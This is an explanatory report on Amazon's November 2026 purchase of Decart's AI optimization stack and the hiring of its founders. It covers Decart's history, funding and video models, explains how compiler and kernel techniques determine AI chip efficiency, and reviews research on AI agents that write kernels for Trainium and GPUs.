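# Amazon's purchase of Decart's AI optimization technology and the hiring of its founders (November 2026)

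## What Amazon agreed to buy, and the background to the deal

On 23 November 2026, Amazon announced that it had agreed to buy the technology behind the Decart Optimization Stack (DOS), software that makes AI models run faster and more cheaply on a given chip. It also agreed to hire the founders and technical team of its developer, Decart, an Israeli startup founded in 2023 and based in Tel Aviv. DOS works with chips from Nvidia and Google, and with Trainium, the AI chip Amazon designs and promotes as a rival to Nvidia's. Amazon did not give a price. *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026) attributes the figure in most headlines, about $7.5 billion, to a person familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg.

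The companies have signed an agreement, but the purchase still has to meet the usual closing conditions, including regulatory approval, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report on the announcement, *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor*. A week later, on 30 November, *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the deal was still awaiting clearance.

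### What Amazon gets and what it leaves behind

Three co-founders are to join Amazon: Decart's chief executive Dean Leitersdorf, his brother Orian Leitersdorf, and Moshe Shalev. Decart's researchers and engineers are to join too, but it is unclear how many there are. *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026), a report in the Israeli business daily Globes, puts Decart's workforce in the hundreds, presumably including some people who do neither research nor engineering.

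Decart also makes its own AI models, but Amazon is not buying those, according to the person who spoke to Bloomberg. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B*, names the two newest, Lucy 2.5 and Oasis 3. Both are world models, which generate an environment or video that responds to a user's actions. Decart tuned Lucy to create content with very little delay and Oasis to produce data for training robots.

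The exclusion rests on one unnamed person's account, but there is little reason to doubt it because it fits Amazon's description of the deal as a purchase of optimization technology plus a team. Some of the optimization work may still be in the excluded models, however. Deutscher notes that Decart used DOS to develop at least one of its own models, and that this model relies on a common technique for speeding up a chip. The people who know those models best are presumably among those leaving for Amazon.

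### What Amazon said, and what others reported

Amazon said it was making the deal because Decart's technology would help it "further optimize both its inference and custom silicon performance". Inference means running a finished AI model, and custom silicon means chips that Amazon designs itself. Faster inference would help on any chip Amazon owns, including Nvidia's, while better custom silicon performance would help Trainium in particular. Amazon also said it had worked closely with Decart since 2025 on improving Trainium's performance, so its engineers had about a year or more to see the software at work before the company agreed to buy it.

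Peter DeSantis, the Amazon senior vice president in charge of its foundational AI models, custom chips and quantum computing, said, "Every leap forward in AI starts with getting more out of every chip." He said more efficient computing brings better training, better reinforcement learning, faster inference, and better models at a lower cost to customers. Dean Leitersdorf said that Amazon offered Decart's team "the scale, the customers, and the infrastructure" to pursue its mission faster than it could alone. Both quotations are typical of deal announcements, and neither contains a number. Decart's performance figures come from Decart itself.

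Globes reported that Amazon is buying the technology through Annapurna Labs, its chip design arm, and that the payment is in shares and depends on targets over five years. It also reported that Amazon will use the technology with two of its chips, Trainium and Inferentia, the latter designed for inference. Before the deal, Anthropic withdrew from advanced talks and Nvidia declined to reopen negotiations, according to i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion after Anthropic talks* (2026).

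According to the statement on Amazon's website, Amazon is acquiring Decart's technology, and the founders and staff are joining as part of the agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, follows that statement in *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026), while Globes describes Amazon as acquiring the company. This report uses the first description because it is Amazon's own, and the difference has legal consequences.

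### Training and inference

The AI models at issue here are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for multiplying and adding them together with the user's input. Training is the process of finding good values for the parameters. The developer feeds the network a huge quantity of text, images or video, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process. Inference comes after training, when the computer runs the recipe on a user's question to produce an answer.

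The two differ in how their costs behave. A common rule of thumb says that inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition) for each token that a language model reads or writes, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training takes about six per token, because the system also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to change each parameter. For a model with *N* parameters, then:

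- training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and the developer pays for them once;
- serving *T* tokens to users takes about 2*NT* operations, and *T* keeps growing for as long as people use the model.

Inference overtakes training when *T* reaches three times *D*. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and 100 million people then use 10,000 tokens each a day, the service processes a trillion tokens a day. After a month, it has done as much arithmetic for its users as training required. These round numbers are invented, but they show why a company with a popular model cares so much about the cost of a single answer. If anything, they understate the chip time inference needs, because a chip that writes text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data.

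Training costs have also risen. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, said at its yearly re:Invent conference that the computing used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was growing more than fourfold a year, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). At fourfold a year, it would grow roughly a millionfold in ten years.

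Training and inference also overlap more than they used to. In reinforcement learning, which DeSantis mentioned, the model makes many attempts at a task and the training system rewards the better ones. Producing those attempts is inference, so software that speeds up inference can also shorten training.

### GPUs, TPUs and Trainium

Most of this arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. The multiplications are largely independent of each other, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because Nvidia developed them to draw images for video games, which also requires doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) omits the graphics hardware and gives most of its space to multiplying matrices. Amazon's Trainium is a specialised AI chip like the TPU,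 and despite its name, it handles inference as well as training.

Trainium3, the newest version on the market when Amazon announced the deal, can perform 2.52 quadrillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, according to the specification Deutscher cites. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token answer, by the rule of thumb above, so one chip at full speed would take about 0.08 seconds. Chips run far below full speed when generating text for a single user, and good software can recover some of the lost speed.

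Amazon also makes Graviton chips for general cloud computing and Nitro chips for the underlying security and networking, as 陆 (2026) explains in *亚马逊收购Decart DOS优化栈，自研芯片软件生态补位战提速*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The chip business's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Uber.

Cloud companies design their own chips partly to save money, since buying from Nvidia means paying Nvidia's profit margin. Guo Tao, an angel investor and AI specialist whom 陆 interviewed, puts more weight on independence: a company with its own chips relies less on outside suppliers and can keep its service steady when supplies run short. Guo adds that general-purpose chips are poorly suited to some newer kinds of work, such as AI agents, and that a company can adapt a design it owns. But designing a chip costs a great deal before the first one ships, so it only makes sense for a company that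 will use enormous numbers of them. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI apparently expect to use that many, since all four are pursuing their own chips.

AWS chief executive Matt Garman told the re:Invent audience on 1 December that the company had built "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" and planned to deploy 2 million more over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). For now, Trainium is an addition to Nvidia's chips, not a replacement, which is one reason software that runs on both might be useful to Amazon.

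### Why software could be worth billions to a chip maker

In October, during the talks, Bishop (2026) noted in *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart, a 3-year-old AI startup* that Decart had not disclosed its revenue. Sales alone probably do not explain the price, so the value to Amazon must lie in what the software does for its chips. As an illustration, if a company has spent $40 billion on AI chips and new software gets a quarter more work out of each, the company has gained the equivalent of $10 billion of chips without having to buy them or find the electricity and buildings for them. The gain recurs with every later purchase for as long as the software keeps its lead. It depends on customers wanting the extra capacity, and on the software beating what the company's own engineers would have managed without it. The second condition is harder to judge from outside, because Amazon already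 has a compiler for Trainium and many people working on it.

A customer whose programs run well on Nvidia's chips has to spend time and money to move them to Trainium, and may not bother even if the chip is good. Guo thinks Amazon is paying for technology that gets more use out of each chip and also makes it easier to move models over, a task Amazon's software has long handled poorly. Amazon also plans to sell Trainium for use outside its own data centres, and Peddie argues that buyers who run the chips without AWS's engineers close at hand will care a good deal about how easy they are to program.

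The chips that Amazon presented at re:Invent, the week after it announced the deal, make the deal somewhat more important. One of them, Trainium3SR, is a version for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra*). *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) treats it as Amazon's entry into the market for low-latency chips, which respond with very little delay. Amazon designed the chip together with a model called Ergo, which can generate 2,200 tokens a second, according to 智东西. It is unclear how much of that speed, if any, comes from Decart's work with Amazon's engineers.

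The next generation, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon now promises ten times the computing performance of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which the chip can fetch numbers from its memory. A year earlier, the targets were six times and four times. If arithmetic speeds up tenfold and fetching only fivefold, the chip has to use each number it fetches in twice as many calculations as on Trainium3 to stay busy. Under the older targets, it would have been one and a half times as many. Trainium4's software will have to achieve that extra reuse, and if regulators approve the deal, Decart's engineers will probably help write it.

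## Decart from its founding in 2023 to the May 2026 funding round

Decart sold optimization software before it had an AI model of its own to show. Its founders saw that software as a step towards a consumer product with a billion users. The company became better known for models that generate video, which Amazon is not buying.

### The founders

Dean Leitersdorf, the chief executive, grew up in Israel, Switzerland and California. He completed three computer science degrees at Israel's Technion, a leading technical university, in five and a half years, mostly while serving in the army, according to Ynetnews' *We could have built a great company to sell to Nvidia*, an interview from around the start of 2025. He finished his doctorate at 23, with research on speeding up large operations such as matrix multiplication. According to an alumni profile, Technion's *Dean Leitersdorf*, his methods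 for multiplying sparse matrices (mostly zeros) across many computers were the fastest for several years running. This theoretical work differs from writing fast code for a particular chip, but both involve dividing up a huge calculation without wasting time moving data.

His younger brother Orian broke his record as the youngest person to earn a Technion doctorate. Orian worked on computers that calculate inside their own memory, which avoids sending data to a processor and back, according to Technion (2024). His group also wrote software that turns commands in Python, a common programming language, into instructions for such a machine, according to DevX. AI compilers do a comparable job for AI chips. Orian joined the founding team only in 2025, as chief scientist, according to Globes' *Anthropic acquisition to make Decart founders billionaires*, although many accounts list him among the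 founders of 2023.

Moshe Shalev, the chief product officer, grew up in an ultra-Orthodox family in Bnei Brak and worked in a butcher's shop while studying accounting in the evenings. He enlisted at 23, already married, and spent 13 years in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, where he became right-hand man to its commander, Yossi Sariel. These details come from *Inside Decart* (2025), a profile in the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist. Sariel later invested in Decart.

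Dean Leitersdorf met Shalev in the unit in 2021, when Shalev came to him with a professional question and they talked in a hallway for four hours.

### Selling software while building models

Decart's two founders registered the company on 7 September 2023. The investor Oren Zeev provided the first money that month, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*. A month after the registration, the army called both founders up for months of reserve duty. They had no product yet, only a broad wish to do something revolutionary in generative AI.

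By December, Decart had software that made Nvidia's chips more efficient, and a customer paying millions of dollars for it. The founders may have managed this so quickly, despite serving in the military, partly because they had started recruiting researchers while Leitersdorf was still a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore. Decart went on to license the software, later named DOS, to cloud providers and AI labs that it did not identify.

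Shalev told Calcalist that everyone had told the founders to keep going in that direction. "It was tempting, especially with the money coming in," he said, but he did not think it was "the big thing". So they kept selling the software and also used it on their own models. Licence income helped pay for computing time, and the optimization made the models cheap enough to offer to the public for free.

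Sequoia Capital, the American venture firm that led Decart's first large funding round, compared this to Google's early years. Its *Partnering with Decart* argued that Google won the search market partly by getting more out of cheap computers than its rivals got from expensive ones. Sequoia had invested in both Google and Decart, so it was not neutral, but the comparison explains why investors who cared about consumer products would back a company that tuned chips.

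Decart's founders approached ten funds in 2024. By their account, about half offered money, and most of the others expected the technology to work but could not tell what the final product would be. One investor also doubted the technology and told the founders that Israelis did not know how to train models, and they hung her photograph on the office wall.

### Oasis, Mirage and Lucy

On 31 October 2024, Decart came out of secrecy and released Oasis, which looked like the building game Minecraft. Decart had trained it on video of people playing Minecraft. Oasis generated each new frame in response to the player's keystrokes and mouse movements, without the map of the world that an ordinary game uses to draw what the player can see.

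The Oasis demo reached a million users in three days and five million within a week. Decart had not expected so many, and Shalev described a night of adding servers while everything seemed to be crashing. Because Oasis was free, the user counts reflect curiosity and are little evidence of what anyone would have paid.

Mirage, which redrew live video in another style as it played, followed in mid-2025. In *Decart raises $100 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, Garfinkle (2025) describes Leitersdorf demonstrating it by turning a Sabrina Carpenter music video into a snowy cartoon and himself into a Lego man. Its successor, Lucy, can also change single objects in the picture. For example, a shopper can see herself in a dress she has not put on, with the fabric moving as she does. The online marketplace eBay is both a customer of and an investor in Decart, according to Doan, Gould and colleagues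 (2026) in *Anthropic said in talks to buy startup Decart for $6 billion*.

Models that generate video frame by frame tend to drift, because a small mistake in one frame feeds into the next. Decart showed Lucy its own flawed output during training so that it would learn to correct such mistakes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026). Lucy 2.5, released in July 2026, also saves one of its own frames a few seconds into a stream and keeps later edits consistent with it.

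Oasis 3, released a month earlier, still drifted badly. It generates realistic street scenes as seen by several cameras on a car. Decart sells it to developers of self-driving cars, who need to test their software in situations too rare or dangerous to stage on a road. The technology site TechCrunch found that the scenes started well and then deteriorated, according to AI Directory's *Decart launches Oasis 3 driving world model API*. Junctions disappeared when the tester drove back to them, the controls responded poorly, and cars sometimes passed through each other. In one test, a New York street gradually turned into a generic Western city, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private technology companies.

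These faults are a nuisance in a game but much more serious in a driving simulator, because a car's software could pass a test it would fail under real physics. Contrary Research considers such test data worse than no data.

Decart charges customers 2 cents per second of live video for Lucy 2.5, or $72 an hour. It has often said that its technology brings the cost of generating video below 25 cents an hour, compared with as much as $1,400 for a Google model. Both Decart figures can be right, since the 25 cents is a claimed running cost, mostly for earlier models. But the $1,400 appears to be what Google charged its customers, so Decart's own price is the fairer comparison. By that measure, Google's model costs about 20 times as much as Decart's, rather than several thousand times as much, though the two models do different jobs.

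### The funding rounds

Decart raised about $456 million in under three years. The figures below mostly follow Contrary Research.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $3 million | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| October 2024 | $21 million | Sequoia Capital | Just over $100 million |
| December 2024 | $32 million | Benchmark | $500 million |
| August 2025 | $100 million | Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Zeev Ventures | $3.1 billion |
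| May 2026 | $300 million | Radical Ventures | Nearly $4 billion |

Dates from October 2024 onwards are announcement dates. Calcalist places the $21 million round in August 2024 and the $32 million round in November. Some sources name Zeev Ventures, Oren Zeev's fund, as a co-leader of the $21 million round.

Decart's valuation rose about fivefold between the first and second announcements and sixfold between the second and third, then much more slowly. If the May 2026 figure includes the new money, as such figures often do, investors valued the existing business at about $3.7 billion, a fifth more than nine months earlier. Six months later, Amazon's reported price for only part of the company was nearly double the May valuation.

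Decart sold only small stakes in its later rounds. On the same assumption, investors paid $100 million for about 3% of the company in August 2025 and $300 million for about 7.5% in May 2026. The three founders still held an estimated 64% between them in August 2026, according to Globes.

### Nvidia's stake and Amazon's role

Nvidia became a shareholder in the 2026 round. It invested about $100 million, according to Globes' *Nvidia invests about $100m in Israel AI co Decart*, which broke the news on 31 March. That would be a third of the round and about 2.5% of the company, far too little to control it. Globes also reported a valuation of $4.5 billion, but the later figure of nearly $4 billion is probably closer, because it comes from the Wall Street Journal's report on the completed round and most other outlets use it. Decart's announcement gave no valuation.

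Nvidia was already Decart's supplier and partner when it invested. In a trial with the American cable company Comcast, Lucy ran on Nvidia equipment inside Comcast's network and responded in under 35 milliseconds. Decart made Nvidia's chips more useful and was also learning to make Google's and Amazon's chips compete with them.

Press coverage is less clear about whether Amazon also invested. Israel National News' *Israeli startup Decart raises $300 million in funding round* said that Nvidia and Amazon had backed the round. Decart's announcement calls Amazon a "strategic customer" and does not include it in the list of new and returning investors. Calcalist's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round* also describes Amazon as a customer, and Nvidia as both an investor and a business partner. The investor list that Doan and colleagues gave in August omits Amazon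 as well.

Amazon almost certainly bought no shares in May. Decart would have had every reason to name Amazon as an investor, and its announcement named much smaller backers, down to individuals. Some readers may have thought Amazon invested because Decart's headline described technology leaders backing it "as both customers and investors" and the text listed Amazon first among the partners. Amazon had a commercial agreement with Decart and a plan to sell its models jointly to AWS customers. AWS had offered those models through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, since December 2025, and Lucy was already running on Trainium3.

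### Revenue and spending

Decart has never published accounts, and the figures it has given are hard to reconcile with outside estimates. Contrary Research puts Decart's revenue at $1 million to $10 million around August 2025. The same month, Leitersdorf said the optimization business alone was bringing in "tens of millions of dollars", according to Calcalist's *Decart hits $3.1 billion valuation on $100 million raise*.

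Some of Decart's other statements from that time help to test both the outside estimate and Leitersdorf's figure. The company said it had spent less than $10 million of its investors' money and had paid for tens of millions of dollars of computing out of revenue. If "tens of millions" means at least $20 million, customers must have paid Decart more than $10 million since its founding, and probably considerably more, because it also had salaries to pay. Spread over nearly two years, that could just about fit the top of the outside estimate. It fits Leitersdorf's figure more comfortably, but all these numbers come from Decart. Investors were paying for what they hoped the company would become, since even on $10 million of revenue a year, a valuation of $3.1 billion was 310 times sales.

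In May 2026, Decart said it was generating "significant revenue" from licensing DOS to cloud providers and AI labs, but gave no figure. After the Amazon announcement, 虎嗅网's *世界模型小天才，套现500亿离场* (2026) pointed out that Decart had not disclosed how many paying customers it had either.

Decart's models seem to have been the weaker part of its business. Globes' *What Anthropic seeks in Israel's Decart* reports that the company struggled to earn stable revenue from them and changed products often as a result, while its optimization software earned most of the money. The article also says the founders and investors realised they needed to sell the company. They were unlikely to be running out of cash three months after raising $300 million, and were more plausibly worried about the cost of keeping up with much larger labs. By Globes' count, Decart had only 106 employees in August 2026, 89 of them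 in Israel. If that count is right, the newspaper's later description of a workforce in the hundreds implies either fast hiring or loose wording.

### The billion-user app

The founders said they were building something different. Every new employee received a written statement that Decart existed to create a company with a billion users. Leitersdorf told Garfinkle that he wanted Decart to be worth a trillion dollars. He argued that AI was already transforming how people look things up, shop and communicate online but had barely touched entertainment, where he saw an opening for Decart. Around the start of 2025, he had said that he and Shalev could have built a good company to sell to Nvidia or another giant but had chosen not to.

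Decart never built the billion-user app it had aimed for. Oasis remained a free demonstration, and Decart sold Lucy and Oasis 3 mainly to businesses and developers. By June 2026, more than 100,000 developers had built something on its models. The optimization software, which Shalev had thought too small an ambition, attracted the buyers.

Leitersdorf was still promoting the video business in July 2026, when he told a conference in Paris that influencers were using Decart's technology on Twitch, TikTok and YouTube. "I really can't imagine being in any other market," he said. By mid-August, Anthropic was in talks to buy Decart and planned to have Decart's staff work on inference and performance, according to Doan and colleagues.

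## How software determines how much work an AI chip does

A chip's advertised speed is how fast it would calculate if all its arithmetic units were always busy, which they rarely are. The chip does its arithmetic in cores, which have a little fast memory, while the AI model's parameters are stored in a much larger and slower main memory. A core has to wait if it finishes a multiplication before the next numbers arrive. It may also wait for its next instruction, or for results from another chip that holds part of the same model. Software controls the order of the work and where each number is stored, so it largely determines how long the cores wait.

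### From a line of code to the cores

Developers usually write a model in a framework such as PyTorch, where one layer may take only a line or two of code. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of numbers called the bias, and applies an activation function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The developer's code contains nothing about cores or memory, so a compiler adds those details. According to Modular's *Choosing the right kernel optimization tool*, the compiler turns the model into a graph of operations, simplifies the graph, works out how to carry out each operation on the target chip, and generates low-level code.

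The result is a set of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation across many cores. The multiplication kernel cuts the matrices into tiles small enough to fit in a core's own memory. A core loads a tile of the input and a tile of the weights, multiplies them, adds the result to a running total and loads the next pair. After the last pair, it writes its part of the answer to main memory. Large tiles let a core use each number many times before discarding it, but tiles that are too large spill back into main memory, which is slower. TVM, one of the first AI compilers, tries thousands of arrangements and keeps the fastest.

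Compilers have had trouble keeping up with new models. *What about TVM, XLA, and AI compilers?* (Lattner, 2025) argues that TVM and Google's XLA suited the simple operations of older neural networks but fell behind when generative AI brought large algorithms closely tied to the hardware. Lattner worked on XLA at Google and now runs Modular, which sells an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But many engineers do write their most important kernels by hand, which supports it. This matters for Amazon because Trainium's compiler is based on XLA.

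### The roofline rule

How fast a kernel can run depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it does for each byte it moves to or from main memory. The limit, known as the roofline, is:

attainable rate = min(peak rate, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

A hypothetical chip can do 1 quadrillion calculations a second (1 petaflop per second) and move 4 trillion bytes a second (4 terabytes). To be fully busy, it must do 250 calculations for each byte it moves. Engineers call a kernel that does fewer calculations per byte memory-bound and one that does more compute-bound.

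When a language model serves one user, the chip has to read all the model's weights for each new token, and it does two calculations with each weight. If the weights are 8-bit numbers, each takes up one byte, so the chip does two calculations per byte and reaches 0.8% of its peak arithmetic speed. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, reading 100 billion weights takes 25 milliseconds. The user therefore gets at most about 40 tokens a second, and doubling the chip's arithmetic speed would not raise that limit.

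Model FLOPS Utilization (MFU) measures how much of the peak a whole model uses:

MFU = (calculations the model needs per item × items per second) / peak rate

An item can be a token or a frame of video. In the example, 200 billion calculations times 40 tokens a second, divided by 1 quadrillion, again gives 0.8%. The formula counts only the calculations the model needs, so if a program repeats some of them to save memory, the repeats don't count. Good software can still have a low MFU. In this example, no software could exceed 0.8% without storing the weights differently or processing more tokens at once. In training, which processes many tokens together, 0.8% would be very poor. MFU figures are therefore comparable only between similar workloads.

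Intensity also varies within a model. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what ran on Alibaba's inference clusters, which have more than 10,000 chips. Matrix multiplication and attention, the step that relates each token to the others, exceeded 100 calculations per byte when run in large batches. Normalization, which rescales numbers between layers, stayed below one however many tokens the chip processed. Five of the 30 operations studied accounted for about 64% of the chip time, so faster kernels for a few operations can speed up a whole service.

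### What the main techniques save and cost

The simplest way to raise intensity is batching, or serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user. With 100 users, the hypothetical chip does 200 calculations per byte and reaches about 80% of its peak. It produces 4,000 tokens a second in total, and each user still gets 40. Above 125 users, calculation speed becomes the limit and every extra user slows the others.

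These figures count only weight traffic. The chip also has to read a separate cache for each user's conversation. If each cache is 1 gigabyte, 100 of them double the traffic, and the chip falls to 40% of its peak and 20 tokens a second per user. Batching can also make requests wait for one another, and a service with few users may never fill a batch.

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits. If the weights shrink from 8 bits to 4, the chip reads half as many bytes, and the single user can get 80 tokens a second. The rounding loses some accuracy. Giving each small block of numbers its own scale factor limits the error, but *MpFA* (2026), a paper on attention kernels for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, points out that the kernel then has to handle the scale factors too.

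Kernel fusion avoids writing results to memory and reading them back between operations. Suppose the layer described earlier receives 10,000 tokens, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and turns each into a list of 10,000. The inputs and weights together take up 20 megabytes at 8 bits per number. The results take up 200 megabytes at 16 bits per number. The bias is small enough to ignore.

| Step | Data moved by separate kernels | Data moved by one fused kernel |
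|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 20 MB read, 200 MB written | 20 MB read |
| Add bias | 200 MB read, 200 MB written | None |
| Activate | 200 MB read, 200 MB written | 200 MB written |
| Total | 1,020 MB | 220 MB |

The multiplication takes 0.2 milliseconds at full speed. The other two steps involve very little arithmetic, but as separate kernels they take 0.1 milliseconds each just to move data. Fusion cuts the total from 0.4 milliseconds to 0.2. Lattner, using a similar example, also says that fusion can sometimes double the speed. The gain is proportionally smaller when the multiplication is bigger. If each input list had 10,000 numbers, the multiplication would take 2 milliseconds and fusion would still save only 0.2 milliseconds.

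FlashAttention, probably the best-known fused kernel, avoids storing a huge table of scores for pairs of tokens by working through it in tiles that fit in the cores' own memory. It gives the same result as ordinary attention and, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), runs two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch code.

Fusion also reduces the number of kernels a chip has to start, which matters when each has little to do. PyTorch's *TokenSpeed-Kernel*, an article on a library of kernels for several makes of chip, reports that starting kernels was one of the main limits on performance for very small batches on AMD's MI355X. But a fused kernel needs more of a core's memory, and there are far too many possible sequences of operations for engineers to write a kernel for each.

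The roofline rule assumes that the chip moves data and calculates at the same time, but simple code does one and then the other. If loading a tile takes 3 microseconds and the calculation takes 4, each tile takes 7. A kernel that loads the next tile during the current calculation needs only 4 microseconds per tile. Overlapping the two can at most double the speed, and it requires space for a second tile. TokenSpeed-Kernel's developers gave up this overlap for medium batches because the space it freed let the chip keep more work in progress.

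A model must be split across chips when it is too big for one chip's memory, and splitting it also speeds up a single user's answer. Eight of the hypothetical chips, each holding an eighth of the weights, could read them in about 3 milliseconds instead of 25. But the chips have to combine their partial results in every layer. If they do this 200 times per token, at 10 microseconds each time, that adds 2 milliseconds, and the user gets about 195 tokens a second instead of 320. Eight chips are then only about five times as fast as one. Software can hide part of the delay by sending one piece of a result while the chip calculates the next.

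Speculative decoding uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, reading its weights only once. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. If it keeps two guesses on average, each pass yields an average of three tokens. If the guessing takes 1 millisecond per pass, the single user gets about 115 tokens a second, up from 40. With the right rule for accepting guesses, the quality of the text does not change. But when a large batch already keeps the chip busy, checking wrong guesses takes time away from other users.

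### Why a kernel for one chip does not suit another

The best tile size depends on how much memory each core has and how fast data reaches it. Other choices depend on which operations have dedicated circuits. Meta runs Nvidia and AMD chips as well as its own. Its paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that its engineers often have to restructure the whole algorithm for another chip, and that an expert takes two to eight weeks to write a version for one platform. A new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes much of that work obsolete.

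FlashAttention shows why even the same company's next chip can need a new kernel. Nvidia's Blackwell generation doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but the circuits that calculate exponentials, which attention also needs, improved less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the exponentials and the data traffic around them became the bottleneck. FlashAttention-4 therefore approximates exponentials with polynomials to depend less on those circuits. Within the Blackwell generation, too, attention kernels written for the consumer chips cannot make full use of the data-centre ones, according to MpFA.

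Efficient kernels can come out long after the chip they run on. *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention kernels for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, took about a year to reach 37% of the chip's peak performance and another year to approach 85%. Early buyers therefore got less than half the attention speed that later software achieved on the same hardware.

Portable kernels run on chips from different makers, but they are slower than kernels written for one maker's chips. On AMD's MI355X, a language model ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast with AMD-specific kernels as with portable ones, according to PyTorch. Makers of new chips have the most work to do because they start without a library of tuned kernels. *Autocomp* (Hong, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) puts software at 40 to 50% of the cost of developing new hardware.

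### AI systems that write kernels for Trainium

Kernel writing suits AI agents because a computer can check whether each attempt gives the right answer and time how long it takes. Autocomp, from the University of California, Berkeley, has a language model pick one optimization from a menu, describe how to apply it, and then write the code. Autocomp tests the results and keeps the six fastest for the next round. It hides most of the menu at random each time because the models otherwise kept choosing the same few options.

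In *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp* (2025), Hong and colleagues tried Autocomp on the first Trainium chip, with up to 72 new versions of a kernel per round for ten rounds. NKI is Amazon's language for Trainium kernels. Autocomp's kernels were on average 1.36 times as fast as the hand-optimized ones in Amazon's tutorials. It also made nine advanced kernels by Amazon's specialists 1.9 times as fast on average. One of the nine became 17 times as fast, partly because Autocomp fitted it to a particular input shape. Without that kernel, the average was about 1.4 times as fast. *Autocomp*, a general paper on the system, reports that optimizing a kernel of more than 300 lines takes a few hours and costs tens of dollars.

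AccelOpt, by researchers at Stanford and Amazon, does not use the expert menu. One agent proposes a change, a second writes the code, and a third records which changes helped, for use in later rounds. On 14 kernels, it raised average performance from 49% to 61% of the roofline limit on Trainium 1, and from 45% to 59% on Trainium 2. Its version of one kernel reached 54.6% of the limit, compared with 52.7% for Amazon's best published version. All this work was on single cores, without communication between chips.

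General-purpose models have needed help to write correct code for Trainium. In *NKI-Agent*, Tang, Huan and colleagues at Amazon (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write 150 kernels, and only 6% of its first attempts were correct. With up to ten rounds of compiling and testing, it got 77% right. The researchers did not measure how fast the kernels ran.

### Results on GPUs

Results on other chips improved quickly during 2026, although many of the headline speedups depend on a weak baseline. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Baidu's kernels for a contest on Nvidia's B200. One that agents wrote without human guidance was 1,591 times as fast as a simple PyTorch version but only 1.03 times as fast as an existing optimized kernel. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch,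 but only 0.88 times as fast once PyTorch could use a faster number format.

Across five operations, the Baidu kernels that agents wrote alone were 1.35 to 13 times slower than those written with human guidance. Yang and colleagues also had disappointing results in July. Their best agent reached 10.7% of the roofline limit on Alibaba's workload, and no agent beat the kernels already in use on the typical operation. But they had deliberately chosen a programming language that the models had hardly seen. When they gave an agent reference kernels and expert notes, it beat the hand-tuned kernels for two attention operations.

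By October, the best model no longer needed help to match experts on B200 kernels. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 26 tasks, with and without written hints about the design of an expert's kernel. The table shows the scores of the three models that solved every task, as percentages of the experts' score.

| Model | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 115% | 143% |
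| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 86% |

The expert kernels came from widely used software, which has to handle more situations than the benchmark covers, so the comparison somewhat favours the models. Even so, the results are a large change from the summer's.

Attention kernels are a harder test because experts have spent years on them. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) first built an autonomous agent with documentation and profiling tools, but its kernels never got past half the speed of FlashAttention-3. They then had a person ask a coding agent short questions whenever it stopped making progress or reported that it had reached a limit. This second agent's finished kernels ran 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. The person sent 162 messages in total, about one for every 71 agent actions.

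### Are kernel engineers still scarce?

Modular says the expertise to write good kernels is rare, and Oliaro and colleagues say expert teams still need months to write the best ones for each new chip. In 2025, that scarcity alone might have justified paying a great deal for such a team. The autumn 2026 results weaken that justification, at least for Nvidia's chips and for operations that are clearly defined and can be reliably tested. At Meta, AI agents already write production kernels in hours instead of weeks.

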